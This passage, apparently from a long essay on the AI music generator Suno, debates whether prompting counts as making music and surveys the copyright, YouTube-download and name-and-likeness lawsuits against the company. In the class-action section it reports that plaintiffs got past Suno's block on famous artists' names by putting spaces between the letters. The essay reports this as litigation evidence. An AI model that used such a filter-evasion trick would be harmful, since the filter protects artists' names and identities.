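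The child did move the sand, though, while a Suno user who types one line leaves nearly everything to the software. If Shulman replies that it doesn't matter what anyone calls this as long as people have fun, he gives up the claim that he is letting people into music. He is then offering a different entertainment that happens to produce songs. There may be nothing wrong with that entertainment, but it doesn't help with the problem he started from, that lack of skill keeps people from the joys of making music.

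His case is much stronger for users who bring something of their own. The poet and the lyricist with the notebook had done real creative work, and Suno or a similar tool supplied the one part of a song they were missing. The same goes for someone who hums a tune, or who has Suno redo a song twenty times because the chorus is wrong. The argument gets weaker as the user does less, so how much it justifies depends on how many of Suno's millions of users are like the poet.

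The other difficulty is that Shulman himself enjoyed practice, which is more or less what he had said most people don't enjoy. He told Sequoia Capital that some of his fondest memories are of making music with friends, and that he didn't even mean performing, because "practice was so much fun". He and his colleagues at Kensho also used to hold jam sessions in a co-founder's basement.

Band practice isn't the same as practicing scales, and nobody gets to play in a good band without doing some of that dull work first. Shulman could fairly reply that this is his point, since most people give up before they reach the good part. But by his own account, part of what made playing in a band good was that "you get really close to people making music". A person typing prompts alone doesn't get that, however good the song is. Shulman seems aware of this. When he demonstrates Suno, he sometimes has an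 audience of hundreds make a song together, which he finds "almost religious", and he hopes users will one day send each other song templates to riff on. Making songs with his five-year-old is closer still to what he remembers, and that depended more on having his child in the room than on the quality of the model.

### "Great music is made by people"

Suno now talks more about musicians than Shulman did on the podcast. On 6 August, Shulman (2026) set out four principles in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, beginning with "Great Music is Made by People". He wrote that technology can't replace the "human experiences, emotions, and imperfections" that give music its meaning. He also described weekly writing camps where artists try the tools, and a programme called Spark that gives grants and mentoring to unsigned musicians. In June, Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno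 Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) reported that Spark's fine print requires those musicians to promote Suno and never criticise it.

Shulman's post still includes the argument about access. He wrote that most of the music people make on Suno is "deeply meaningful", and mentioned lullabies and songs for a partner, but he didn't say how he knows. In 2024, Suno and Udio users were publishing songs about cheese as well as songs for birthdays and mothers.

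The new slogan is consistent with Shulman's earlier statements. He has always counted the person who writes the prompt as a maker, and he had told Sequoia Capital that the best music will always need human guidance. The slogan shifts the emphasis from how little skill people need to how much they matter, but it leaves open the awkward question of what a person has to do for the music to count as theirs.

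A Munich court had ruled against Suno in a copyright case on 31 July, and Simpson, in *We have “a clear set of principles”*, treated the post as an attempt to limit the damage. She pointed out that it didn't reveal what music Suno had trained on or how artists might be paid. McEvoy (2026), in *Guilt-free AI?*, described music AI firms in general starting to talk about ethics and transparency amid a growing backlash. But the post wasn't entirely a reaction to the ruling. Suno had said the year before that it would change its policy on downloads, and it already refused prompts for named artists.

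Suno's most concrete change is to its download policy. *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on 10 August that free users would get seven downloads in total. From 3 September, Pro subscribers would get 20 a month and Premier subscribers 60. Music Business Worldwide reported that neither group had a limit before then. Suno said that "a healthy music ecosystem is built on human creativity" and that the caps would make it harder for "bad actors" to export songs in bulk. It also promised watermarks and audio fingerprints so that streaming services could recognise its songs. TechRadar's *'Great music is made by people'*, an opinion piece by Graham Barlow, called this an attempt to fix a problem that Suno's success had helped create.

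If Shulman is right about creative entertainment, the download caps should hardly bother most users. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* explains that they can still play and share every song on Suno without limit, and that downloading the same song again, or its separate parts, doesn't count twice. A parent on the free plan can keep making lullabies but will have to pay to download the eighth. Suno gains from that, and it also sells extra downloads to subscribers who run out. It exempts Premier subscribers' work in Studio from the caps. That is convenient for musicians, but unless Suno polices it in some other way, it looks just as convenient for anyone who wants to export songs in bulk and can afford $30 a month.

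## The case against: the work is the point

Shulman treats practice as something people have to get through to make music, so an easier way to make it looks like a plain benefit to anyone who couldn't put in the practice. His more thoughtful critics reply that the work, including the work nobody much enjoys, is a large part of what makes music worth making. Their argument doesn't depend on practice being fun, and some of them don't think it is.

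Ge Wang makes the argument most fully. He teaches music and computer science at Stanford University, directs laptop orchestras and co-founded Smule, a mobile music company, so he is not hostile to computers. He once wanted to build something like Suno. In 2001, on his way to start a doctorate at Princeton, he told a guitarist at a party that he planned to make the world's most advanced automatic composing machine. The guitarist asked what the point was. Wang never found an answer that satisfied him, and wrote a programming language for musicians instead.

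### Wang's helicopter

Soon after the podcast, Wang wrote in *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* that Shulman's claim about the majority of people is misleading but partly true. Musicians spend vastly more time practicing than on stage, hikers put up with blisters and mosquitoes, and gamers choose punishingly difficult games. Wang writes that these people arguably don't enjoy most of the time they spend on these activities, but choose to do them anyway.

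Wang denies that this is a reason to remove the difficulty. He thinks the process, including its challenges, is often what makes an activity "ultimately meaningful and fulfilling". He accepts Shulman's point about momentary enjoyment but disputes what it implies about overall value, much as Stebbings did with his runners. A survey showing that most practice is unpleasant therefore wouldn't count against Wang's view unless it also showed that people find practice pointless.

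Wang likens Suno to a seller of helicopter tickets who tells mountaineers that climbing is unpleasant and asks why they don't fly to the summit. This is partly a joke about Shulman's commercial motive, but it also makes a serious point. A climber who flew would reach the top without having done what she came to do. The analogy works less well for people who only want the view, and someone who wants a birthday song for her mother may be like them.

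Wang also writes that skipping the process is like "playing" a hard video game by handing the controller to someone else and giving general directions from the couch. This is closer to Suno than his other comparison, because the person on the couch still decides something. Wang admits that this would be an experience, "maybe even an enjoyable one", but a fundamentally different one from playing.

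He writes that there should be "room for that, too", meaning generating songs, as long as people keep room to labour over their own work. He is much harsher about Suno, which he accuses of creating "a new generation of consumers" while claiming to offer tools for art, and he worries about which creative muscles will atrophy. He gives no evidence for these predictions about what Suno's users will stop doing. They would come true if people generated songs instead of learning to play, but less would be lost if people generated songs instead of scrolling through an app, which is the alternative Shulman has in mind.

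### Choosing the harder way

Philosophers of games have explained in more detail why anyone would refuse the helicopter. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, used the same image to introduce Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* came out in 1978. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes Suits's short definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept a rule against it because without such rules there would be no golf. Suits calls this willingness the lusory attitude, from the Latin for play.

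Music only partly fits the definition. Musicians don't usually choose obstacles for their own sake. A guitarist who finds an easier fingering will use it, and a producer who can correct a wrong note with the mouse rarely asks the band to play the song again. They want the song as well as the challenge. Hurka says that the goal in golf is trivial and that, fun aside, all the value lies in meeting the challenge. But he thinks a cure for a disease or a work of art matters in itself, and that succeeding at something difficult adds a separate value. On his account, a generated song can be good, but generating it isn't much of an achievement.

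Suits also imagined a utopia in which people get whatever they want by snapping their fingers. He thought they would eventually go back to building houses by hand, for the challenge. Suno brings that world slightly closer for songs. A woman who wanted a country song about her own road trip used to have to learn to write and play one, or find people who could. Now she can have it in a minute, so if she takes up the guitar, it will be mostly because she wants to play it. If Suits is right, plenty of people will still want to. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. But Suits's utopians know they would enjoy carpentry, whereas a child who has only ever generated songs may never find out whether she likes playing.

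The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen puts less weight on success. His book *Games: Agency as Art* describes players who take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle and don't much mind whether they win. Hurka (2022), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, summarises the book's central claim as being that games give players aesthetic experiences, above all of their own agency. For instance, a climber can find her own movements graceful.

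Nguyen (2020), in *The Arts of Action*, extends the idea beyond games to social tango, wandering around Istanbul and cooking. He draws on the food writer John Thorne, who thinks modern food culture teaches people to see cooking as a chore on the way to a meal. Following a good recipe to the letter may produce a better dish, but the cook loses much of the pleasure of noticing, deciding and adjusting. That is close to Wang's complaint about Suno, though Nguyen is not writing about AI. Nguyen classes musical performances as traditional "arts of objects" because he is thinking of the audience, who listen to something outside themselves, but his account of action fits well with the pianist's own experience of playing.

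However, Nguyen's example of a Turkish breakfast would better support Shulman's view. The diner gets small dishes of cheese, olives, jam and bread, and enjoys deciding how to put together each bite, though she hasn't cooked any of it. Somebody who compares two generated songs, keeps one and asks for a gospel choir in the chorus could enjoy making those choices in much the same way. Whether she does depends on how interesting the choices are, and a person who types one line and keeps the result makes hardly any.

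### Finding the song by working on it

Wang's remaining argument is that the work shapes the song as well as the person making it. He quotes the composer John Cage, who wished in 1966 for a computer that "increases the work for us to do" rather than saving labour. Wang found the line in a doctoral exam by Nick Shaheed, a student at his research centre, who applied it to his own music. Shaheed starts with a very basic idea and builds the piece by trying it out and tweaking it, unlike Mozart in the film *Amadeus*, who starts with the finished piece in his head. Without that effort, Shaheed says, the result would be very different, and probably worse.

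If Shaheed is right, Suno's usual description of creativity leaves something out. In *Introducing Visuals*, Brody (2026), Suno's chief product officer, wrote that people with the right tools can "feel the joy of bringing an idea to life", which assumes that the idea comes first. Shri Khalpada, a technologist and musician, responded to the podcast remark by writing that you find the idea "by playing, by making mistakes, by following something unexpected" (quoted by all_summer_beauty in *Is music just sound?*, a post on the forum Tildes). He thinks software that delivers the finished song at once removes that discovery. But he grants that parts of the process are tedious and that an experienced producer might usefully test a melody with AI (quoted in FlowingData's *Choose the real music vs generated*, 2026).

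The best evidence against Khalpada comes from Jeff Kaiser, the lyricist whose words sat in a notebook for thirty years. His guest post for Hypebot describes a long process of trial and error. His first prompt asked for a slow country song with a male singer and an acoustic guitar. The result exhilarated him, but he wanted more, and two of the songs he tried next took dozens of passes. When a version had a melody worth keeping, he kept it and built on it. A later prompt ended by excluding organ and glossy pop sheen, which he had learned to rule out by hearing them. He writes, "You find the song you want by hearing the ones you don't", which Khalpada could also have written about the piano.

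What Kaiser learned is another matter. He says he was guessing, not diagnosing, and that ChatGPT and other chatbots supplied words for the sounds he wanted. His breakthrough was a seven-page guide to prompting that "wasn't about music", as he puts it, but about Suno. The first song he made with its full method came out right on the first pass. To Kaiser this was progress. By Shaheed's reasoning he had also lost something, because a song that arrives in one go has fewer chances to turn into something its maker didn't plan. (Experienced songwriters sometimes get a song right at once too, and nobody holds it against them.)

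The repeated attempts may not be much fun either. Khalpada warns that prompting can start to feel like playing a slot machine, and all_summer_beauty recognised the feeling from using random generators to draw maps for Dungeons & Dragons. They found the finished maps fascinating, but the time spent rerolling "mostly just sucks". If Suno's users feel the same, Shulman's complaint about how people spend most of their music-making time would apply to his own product. But this is one person's experience with maps, and Kaiser happily lost whole afternoons to the same routine.

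### Is prompting a way of making music?

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal quoted Shulman predicting that far more people would be doing music "in a really active way". O'Brien replied in The Verge with *No, typing an AI prompt is not ‘really active’ music creation*. As a musician, he found it insulting to apply the phrase to someone who asks for a jazz-rap track with a trumpet solo at 96 beats per minute. He considered whether Shulman might have meant Suno Studio and decided cutting up generated tracks was more involved than pressing a button but still not really active. He was writing about the first version of Studio, and the current one is harder to dismiss.

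Kennelty (2026), in *AI-Generated Music Isn’t Art, Its Creators Aren’t Creators*, makes a ruder version of Sturm's restaurant comparison. He orders a pizza by typing what he wants into a website, a process takes place out of sight, and the pizza arrives, but he doesn't call himself a chef. When users protest that they have to prompt repeatedly, he replies that this is called editing. He may have conceded more than he meant to, since editing is skilled work and can change a piece completely.

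Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had the same argument at length. One called Suno "interdimensional Spotify", a service that fetches the song you describe from whichever dimension has already made it. On this view a prompt is a search, and finding a song this way is no more creative than finding one in a record shop. Another objected that people listen to the result, reflect and write a new prompt, and that this dialogue can lead to a song that neither the person nor the model would have reached alone.

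A third commenter pointed out that we already give artistic credit, though inconsistently, to people who mostly direct the work of others. Film critics treat the director as the author of a film, though she may not act, light the set or write the music. Comics readers seldom give editors that credit, even when an editor has helped to define the characters. Custom decides some of these cases but can't decide all of them, because a good director makes hundreds of decisions about what reaches the screen and can usually explain them.

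Kennelty is rude, but he suggests a useful test. He wants a musician to be able to tell him "why you're hearing what you're hearing". Kaiser could explain the words, the rasp in the voice and the missing organ, but probably not why the tune rises where it does. Kaiser is writing songs with software that does the composing. One Hacker News commenter, who records his own guitar and has Suno add a full band, could explain most of the tune, and he is making music by any reasonable standard. A person who types "upbeat 1990s hip-hop about a road trip" can explain only the subject and the genre, so it is misleading to say she made the music.

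None of this is a reason not to generate songs. Suits distinguishes players from cheats, who want a game's goal but ignore its rules, and someone who isn't playing can't cheat. A person who takes a helicopter to a summit does nothing wrong unless she says she climbed the mountain. Much of the anger at people who generate a song and then call themselves musicians makes sense in these terms.

### Drum machines, samplers and Auto-Tune

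Shulman has a historical reply. He told the Guardian, in remarks that Simpson reported, that Suno is another tool, and that technology "pushes music forward" and leads to new genres. A drum machine saves its user years of drumming practice, and a preset saves the work of designing a sound. If the problem is skipping difficult work, Wang should object to drum machines and presets too.

A musician with a drum machine still has to decide where the beats go, and she can stumble on a good pattern by getting one wrong. A preset gives her a sound but no tune. Sampling can involve even more work. One Hacker News commenter describes building a melody from a single sampled note and turning a soft violin into a monster's roar. Kennelty makes a similar point about PaulXStretch, a program that stretches recordings into enormous soundscapes, saying that he has to find something to put into it and then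 work out what to do with the result.

The argument also doesn't condemn all computer-generated music. According to Duke University's *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In*, the composer John Supko and his collaborator spent years designing an "artificial mind", then shaped its material further into a 26-track album. One of Wang's students built a program that watches for seductive glances and plays cheesy saxophone music in response. Wang was delighted with it. It uses AI, does nothing useful, and gave its inventor more work to do, as Cage recommended.

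Tools should then be judged by how much they leave their users to decide and discover. This is awkward for critics who sneer at Suno's users, because they should be no more impressed by somebody who drags a few ready-made loops into GarageBand, Apple's free music program. That person hasn't written or played a note, and has done little more than somebody who types a prompt.

Some critics distinguish Suno from earlier tools on grounds other than effort. Can't Get Much Higher's *Don't Believe the AI Lies* accepts that a drum machine can replace a drummer, but objects to Suno because it can't work without other people's recordings. Khalpada points out that drum machines never produced seven million songs a day by themselves. Both differences are real, but they concern permission and quantity, and would remain even if prompting were hard work.

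People have often been wrong to write off new music technology, which gives Shulman's reply some support. But some people who hesitate over Suno don't habitually reject new tools. Hearing Things' *Do I Really Have to Care About AI Music Now?* is by a writer who scoffed when Jay-Z pronounced Auto-Tune dead in 2009 and takes pride in avoiding knee-jerk rejections, but who finds that generative AI is testing this openness as nothing has before.

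### "Faster, cheaper, and lonelier"

Adam Neely, a bassist with more than 1.8 million YouTube subscribers, is more concerned about other people. For a long video about Suno, parts of which appear in New Savanna's *Adam Neely* (2026), he questioned followers who used the software. Their answers to one question were about saving time, saving money and replacing friends, and he noticed that none mentioned anything musical. He concluded that Suno lets people make the same music "faster, cheaper, and lonelier". Most of the users he questioned also felt that what they made with it wasn't particularly unique to them.

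He was most struck that hardly anyone could name an influence, which he says any other musician could do for hours. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he had asked for their favourite *AI musicians* who had influenced them, and many replied that they had no AI influences. A Suno user who grew up listening to Dolly Parton could truthfully have given the same answer. The survey was also informal, and followers of a music theory channel are an unusual group.

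Neely's broader worry doesn't depend on the survey. In an April 2026 podcast interview, transcribed by Nickels in *Adam Neely on the Hidden Cost of AI Music*, he describes "solipsistic listening", in which people love the songs they have generated and ignore everybody else's. The host, Jade Prieboy, admitted to doing this with her own lyrics and said she could easily have invited a friend over to jam. When Neely played at weddings, guests would rush to the dance floor and scream along to ABBA because they all knew the songs. He thinks that if everyone listens to private music, talking about it will be like hearing friends discuss a television series you haven't seen.

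He also rejects the idea that musicians want speed. "I don't think anybody goes into music because they want to be productive", he said, though the industry forces them to be. He happily uses software that isolates the bass line of an old recording, because it does one specific job and helps him teach.

The musicologist Christopher Small gave the general theory behind this view in his 1998 book *Musicking*. He argued that music is something people do together, not a collection of works, and that its meaning lies largely in the relationships among those taking part. This supports Neely, since it makes a finished song on a phone only a small part of what music is for. But Small counted dancing, rehearsing and listening, even to a recording, as taking part, so his theory doesn't support the claim that Suno's users aren't doing music at all. He would be more interested in who else was taking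 part.

People often use Suno alone, but teenagers often practise scales alone too. Neely himself recalls metal guitarists who started out alone in their bedrooms, posting riffs on internet forums, and he advises lonely musicians to do something similar. Suno's users can share songs too. One of Brody's examples is a voice memo that became a wedding song, presumably played to the guests, although they wouldn't have known the words as they would with ABBA. Loneliness is a fair objection to one way of using Suno, but it depends much more on the user's habits than on how she makes the song.

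### People who tried and gave up

Wang's argument is weakest for people who quit. He writes that the frustrations of learning can lead to something fulfilling "if one sticks with the process", and his hikers and musicians all did. Shulman's reply to Stebbings, that people who still run are a biased selection, applies just as fairly to Wang's examples.

One Hacker News commenter is such a person. The user, who is about forty, took music lessons as a child but could never carry a tune or keep a rhythm, and supposes that dyslexia must feel similar. The user still wanted to make music after the lessons stopped. After years of writing poetry, the user could finally set it to music with Suno, and felt like a film character who has just been given superpowers. The commenter admits that the songs aren't good but says it feels awesome anyway.

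Suits's definition requires a *voluntary* attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and this commenter never chose to be unable to keep time. Kaiser couldn't play and had nobody to give his words to, so he wasn't turning down an easier way of hearing his songs to enjoy the challenge, either. A mountaineer can refuse the helicopter because she is able to climb, but someone who can't climb would just stay at the bottom, and it would be odd to admire her for refusing.

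The critics' best answer is that beginners have other ways to start making music. O'Brien points out that GarageBand comes free with every Mac, that FL Studio costs $99 once, against $288 a year for the Suno plan that includes Studio, and that most people could learn the basics of such programs in a couple of hours. Kennelty would be quite happy if people bought a mixer and ten guitar pedals and made a god-awful noise, so long as they put some time into it. If the value lies in the process, the results needn't be good, and a beginner who knows three chords can already make choices and useful mistakes.

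That is a good reply to people who gave up because they didn't sound like professionals. They may have been judging themselves by the wrong standard, and Suno's polished singers won't correct that. But Shulman was complaining about the skill that making music takes, and O'Brien's prices are only relevant to a complaint about money. A couple of hours with GarageBand won't give anybody a decent singing voice. Khalpada suggests that many people who think they want to make music really want more of a feeling they already get from other people's music. That may be true of somebody who types one line out of curiosity, but not of Kaiser, who wanted to hear his own words sung, or of the commenter who had already tried the lessons.

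## The objection about consent and pay

Many musicians would object to Suno even if Shulman were right about how people feel while they practise. They complain that the company trained its models on their recordings without asking or paying them, and that complaint doesn't depend on whether they enjoyed making the recordings.

The remark still made the complaint more bitter, because Shulman was calling the work behind Suno's training data a chore. Suno's users can skip the practice only because other people did it. Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) make this point in their *Class Action Complaint* against Suno, in response to Shulman's prediction on the same podcast that skill would matter a lot less. They argue that Suno can say so only because it has appropriated musicians' "accumulated skill". This is a better reply than most of those Shulman got in January 2025, because even if practice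 is long and dull, the question of who should earn money from it remains.

Tift Merritt, a singer-songwriter who co-chairs the Artists Rights Alliance, told the Associated Press that AI companies had built their business on musicians' intellectual property "without transparency, consent, or payment". She added that "ours has been consumed in order to replace us". According to the story, which WBUR carried, she helped organise "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a campaign that urges AI companies to license music and has supporters including Cyndi Lauper and Bonnie Raitt. In February 2026 she and six others signed an open letter that called Suno a "smash and grab" business.

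According to the same letter, many musicians "are embracing responsible AI as a tool for creation". Merritt's objection is therefore quite different from Ge Wang's. She would have much less to complain about if Suno had licensed every recording and paid every musician, but that would not address Wang's objection.

### "Stock standard"

Shulman told Stebbings that training on copyrighted music was "stock standard" and something "every AI company does". Complete Music Update treated this as an admission that could damage Suno in court, but it can't have surprised the labels' lawyers. In its 2024 answer to their lawsuit, Suno had already said that it built its model by showing it tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included theirs. The labels quote that answer in a later complaint, which PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, summarises in *Universal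 and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

It is a weak defence to say that "every AI company does" it. Shulman may have been no worse than his competitors, but that doesn't mean any musician agreed to it.

Suno makes a more interesting argument when it likens its models to a child who learns to make rock music by listening to rock music. Isbell and colleagues reply that no human could hear even a fraction of a per cent of the music online in a lifetime, and that the child has no direct commercial purpose. The difference in scale is real, but it's hard to say why learning from tens of millions of records should need permission if learning from a hundred doesn't. Copying is a firmer distinction, because copyright law regulates it. Suno's engineers had to download and store the files before a model could learn anything, while the child doesn't have to copy the records.

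In his other reply, Shulman accused the music business of a "fixed pie mentality", in which everyone fights over the same sum of money, and said he wanted "a bigger, more vibrant music industry" with far more people taking part. Fans might pay to remix a song by a musician they love, for example, as Suno's users had done in a contest with the producer Timbaland. He thought paying musicians by their share of streams didn't properly account for that kind of interaction.

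He may well be right that the total can grow. Suno's $300 million in annual recurring revenue must include a good deal from people who had never paid for anything similar. But musicians can earn less while their industry earns more, and their share of the growth depends on their bargaining power. Normally they or their labels can refuse permission to use their recordings, but Suno used the recordings first and negotiated later, which weakened their position considerably.

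At least one investor saw the lack of label deals as an advantage. Antonio Rodriguez of Matrix Partners told Rolling Stone in March 2024 that he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had already had deals with labels, because the founders "needed to make this product without the constraints". Universal and Sony quote him in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026). In April 2024 Shulman said that Suno was thinking about how to compensate musicians eventually, but that "right now there's just no good way to do that", according to the ABA Journal. Nineteen months later, Suno reached a deal with Warner to compensate musicians. By then, investors valued the company at nearly five times as much as in May 2024.

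### Fair use

Companies belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record groups, sued Suno in Boston in June 2024. Mitch Glazier, head of their trade body, the RIAA, accused Suno and its competitor Udio of exploiting artists' work "without consent or pay". Shulman answered that "our technology is transformative", as the Los Angeles Times' *Major record labels sue AI companies for allegedly stealing copyrighted music* (2024) reported.

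"Transformative" is a term from the law of fair use, the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Suno copied whole recordings, and recorded music is among the most creative kinds of copyrighted work, so the second and third factors do little to help Shulman. The dispute is mainly about purpose and the market.

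Suno says the purpose of training its models on recordings is to make something new. The labels say Suno's songs serve the same purpose as the recordings, which is to entertain and move people. Both descriptions are accurate. The court must decide whether to look mainly at the training, which extracts patterns from millions of recordings, or at the songs that Suno's customers pay for.

The labels describe several kinds of harm to the market. An advertiser who would have licensed a song might generate a soundalike for almost nothing. AI companies that can use recordings freely have no reason to pay for them. Generated songs might also cause what lawyers call market dilution, becoming so numerous that each human-made recording earns less, even if no generated song resembles it.

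Shulman says that Suno's active users generally don't take their songs anywhere else, which is evidence of a sort against dilution. If he's right, most generated songs never compete on Spotify, although people listening to their own songs on Suno aren't listening to anyone else's. His deal with Warner supports the labels' argument about the second kind of harm, because it shows that AI companies will pay for recordings when they have to.

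To show that Suno had trained on their recordings, the labels gave it the original lyrics of famous songs and descriptions that left out the titles but sometimes named the artist. They got 29 results resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", including one with the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". Another user asked only for "70s pop" and got "Prancing Queen", sung by voices much like ABBA's. A third song opened with the audio signature of the producer CashMoneyAP, whom the prompt didn't mention. The labels don't currently claim that these songs infringe copyright. Now that Suno admits to training on tens of millions of recordings, the tests matter less as proof of copying, but they suggest that its models could retain recognisable pieces of particular recordings.

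### The YouTube recordings

How Suno got the recordings has become a separate dispute. On 25 August 2026 the labels added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Every YouTube video has a visible address for its page and a hidden one for the file. YouTube encrypts the hidden address with a rolling cipher, a method it changes from time to time, so that ordinary users can play a video but can't keep an unrestricted copy.

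Suno admitted in its 1 September answer that it had downloaded training audio from YouTube with a program called YT-DLP, Music Business Worldwide reported. It disputed the labels' right to bring the claim and accused them of trying to extend an unlawful monopoly over music. The parties also disagree about whether the rolling cipher is the kind of lock that US law forbids breaking.

This claim could matter as much as fair use, because the labels argue that fair use is no defence to breaking a digital lock. If the judge agrees, Suno could win on training and still be liable for how it got the files.

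The sums at stake have also grown. The labels' first complaint named 560 recordings as examples. After seeing Suno's training data, they tried to add 61,026 more works, but on 18 August Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused and suggested a separate suit. Universal and Sony filed one a month later, over 60,202 recordings. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, the 560 recordings would cost Suno $84 million and the 60,202 about $9 billion, far more than its $5.4 billion valuation. A court could award much less, or nothing, but Shulman's assurance on the podcast that "the company's not dead" if the labels win now looks less certain.

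Suno answered the second suit on 20 October and made the same admission about YouTube. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno pleaded fair use and copyright misuse, the defence that an owner has abused its copyright. Ten days later it asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. That ruling won't come soon, since the motions that could decide the first case without a trial are due by 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

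### The licensed models

Warner's companies were among the plaintiffs in the labels' original *Complaint*, but Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026. Suno then signed deals with BMG and, on 8 September 2026, with Believe. It released v6 the next day and retired its older models.

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said that v6 was trained on licensed recordings, whose owners had agreed to that use, and on data about which songs users preferred. He said it included no data from Universal or Sony. If that is accurate, Suno has shown that it can build a good model without the two largest record companies. This is awkward for the labels, who argued that Suno couldn't produce such convincing music without their recordings, but it also makes Suno's original copying look less necessary.

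Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's preference data is one possible route, though the labels may mean a different one. Before September, users could only have compared songs made by the older models. A model trained on those choices may be indirectly influenced by the unlicensed recordings, even if it is never trained on the recordings themselves.

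Retiring the older models doesn't settle the first lawsuit either. The labels say Suno infringed their rights when it copied the recordings, whatever it did afterwards. Suno also gained most of its users and its $5.4 billion valuation with the models it has now withdrawn.

Universal and Sony do not object to AI music as such. In their complaint against Suno, they say there is room for AI and human musicians to work together, provided that AI companies pay for licences. Universal settled with Udio and licensed its recordings to it. The deal stopped Udio's users from downloading their own songs, and many left. Sony had not settled with Suno or Udio by February 2026.

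Songwriters have a separate claim, because copyright in a song is distinct from copyright in a recording of it. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued Suno in January 2025 and won in the Munich Regional Court on 31 July 2026. Green (2026) called the win historic in *Humans 1, AI 0*. That may prove premature, since Suno disputes the ruling and was considering an appeal in September, according to Schwarzkopp (2026) in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*. German law has no general fair use defence, so the ruling is a poor guide to how the court in Boston will decide.

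Other rights holders have also sued Suno. Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, sued in November 2025, and SOCAN, the Canadian one, sued in September 2026. The publisher Round Hill Music sued in August for damages it says could exceed $1 billion, and says it doesn't intend to settle. In November, groups that own the rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks filed more lawsuits (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

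### Whose consent?

When Warner licenses a recording to Suno, the people who played on it may not have consented. Merritt told the Associated Press that she was particularly worried about labels making deals with AI companies that leave out independent artists.

Musicians with labels have reasons to worry too. In June 2026 the musicians' union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The union points out that the labels had accused Suno and Udio of replacing human artists, and says they are now letting the same companies do that. The criticism is fair, because the labels expressed much concern for musicians in their complaint, but a settlement protects musicians only if they receive some of the money.

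Independent musicians have brought their own cases. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025) in *Justice v. Suno* alleges that Suno's songs mimic the sound and even the voices of real artists and compete with them. Woulard, Burjek and colleagues' *Complaint* (2025) names as plaintiffs a Chicago firefighter who sings in an R&B band, a father and son who record folk rock at home, and four members of a band that began as a passion project in Dubai. The last two groups say they aren't full-time musicians. Their songs have had thousands of streams, which pay very little.

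These plaintiffs don't fit well into Shulman's account of music. They have other jobs, taught themselves or each other enough to make records, and presumably kept going because they liked it. Shulman wants more people to take part in music, but these plaintiffs already did, and they say that Suno copied their work too.

Isbell and colleagues object to the use of musicians' names and identities, which no record company can license away. They filed their class action on 31 August 2026, relying mainly on state laws that let people control the commercial use of their identity. They report typing only a musician's name into Suno and getting a song in a similar style. "Ed Calle", the name of a saxophonist among the plaintiffs, produced Latin jazz. "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", the real name of the rapper Common, produced reflective hip-hop with a lyric about "three names, one man". Suno blocked some famous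 names, but the plaintiffs got round this by putting spaces between the letters, as in "t a y l o r s w i f t".

Shulman had said on the podcast that Suno would scold anyone who asked for an Ariana Grande song, so the results are embarrassing, but it is less clear what they show about the training. Isbell and colleagues conclude that Suno's model must have indexed musicians by name. But Suno uses a language model to write lyrics and expand prompts into fuller descriptions before it generates any sound. A language model trained on text about Ed Calle could turn his name into "Latin jazz" and "saxophone" even if the audio model's training data never included the name. Suno similarly says that its current models convert artists' names into general descriptions of music. That would explain how the feature works, but it wouldn't settle whether Suno may profit from it.

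On 24 November, sixteen more musicians and estates, including The Chicks, joined the case, bringing the total to twenty. They say that v6 still responds to their names, and that using the name "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, thinks the plaintiffs may have found a serious weakness. On 25 November, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the musicians had replaced the complaint it was aimed at. She hadn't necessarily accepted any of their arguments, so her decision is weaker evidence for Houghton's view than the headline suggests.

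### The remark in court

The remark made people very angry, but lawyers have shown little interest in it. No known filing against Suno quotes it. The labels left it out when they amended their complaint nineteen months after the podcast, though they quote Shulman, another founder and Rodriguez about training data. Isbell and colleagues come closest to quoting it. They take Shulman's line about skill from Complete Music Update's report of the podcast, and their footnote gives the report's headline, which has him saying that making music "sucks".

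The lawyers were probably right to leave the remark alone, because proving that she enjoys her work would not help a musician's case. Fair use depends on what Suno copied, why, and how the copying affected the market. The claims about names and voices depend on what Suno did with them.

### The incubator

Suno has also tried to win musicians over directly through Spark, the incubator it launched in June 2026. Besides the grants, Suno promises marketing support and a partner manager. Participants must promote each song on several social media platforms and highlight that they made it with Suno. The ban on criticism that Stereogum reported is in a clause called "Good Vibes Only".

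Sponsors often demand publicity, many contracts forbid one side to disparage the other, and no musician has to apply. But the non-disparagement clause makes praise from Spark's musicians almost worthless as evidence of what musicians think of Suno. Shulman told Stebbings that most of the artists he talks to "use and love Suno", and admitted that they were a biased sample. Adding musicians who have signed away the right to complain would make the sample more biased.

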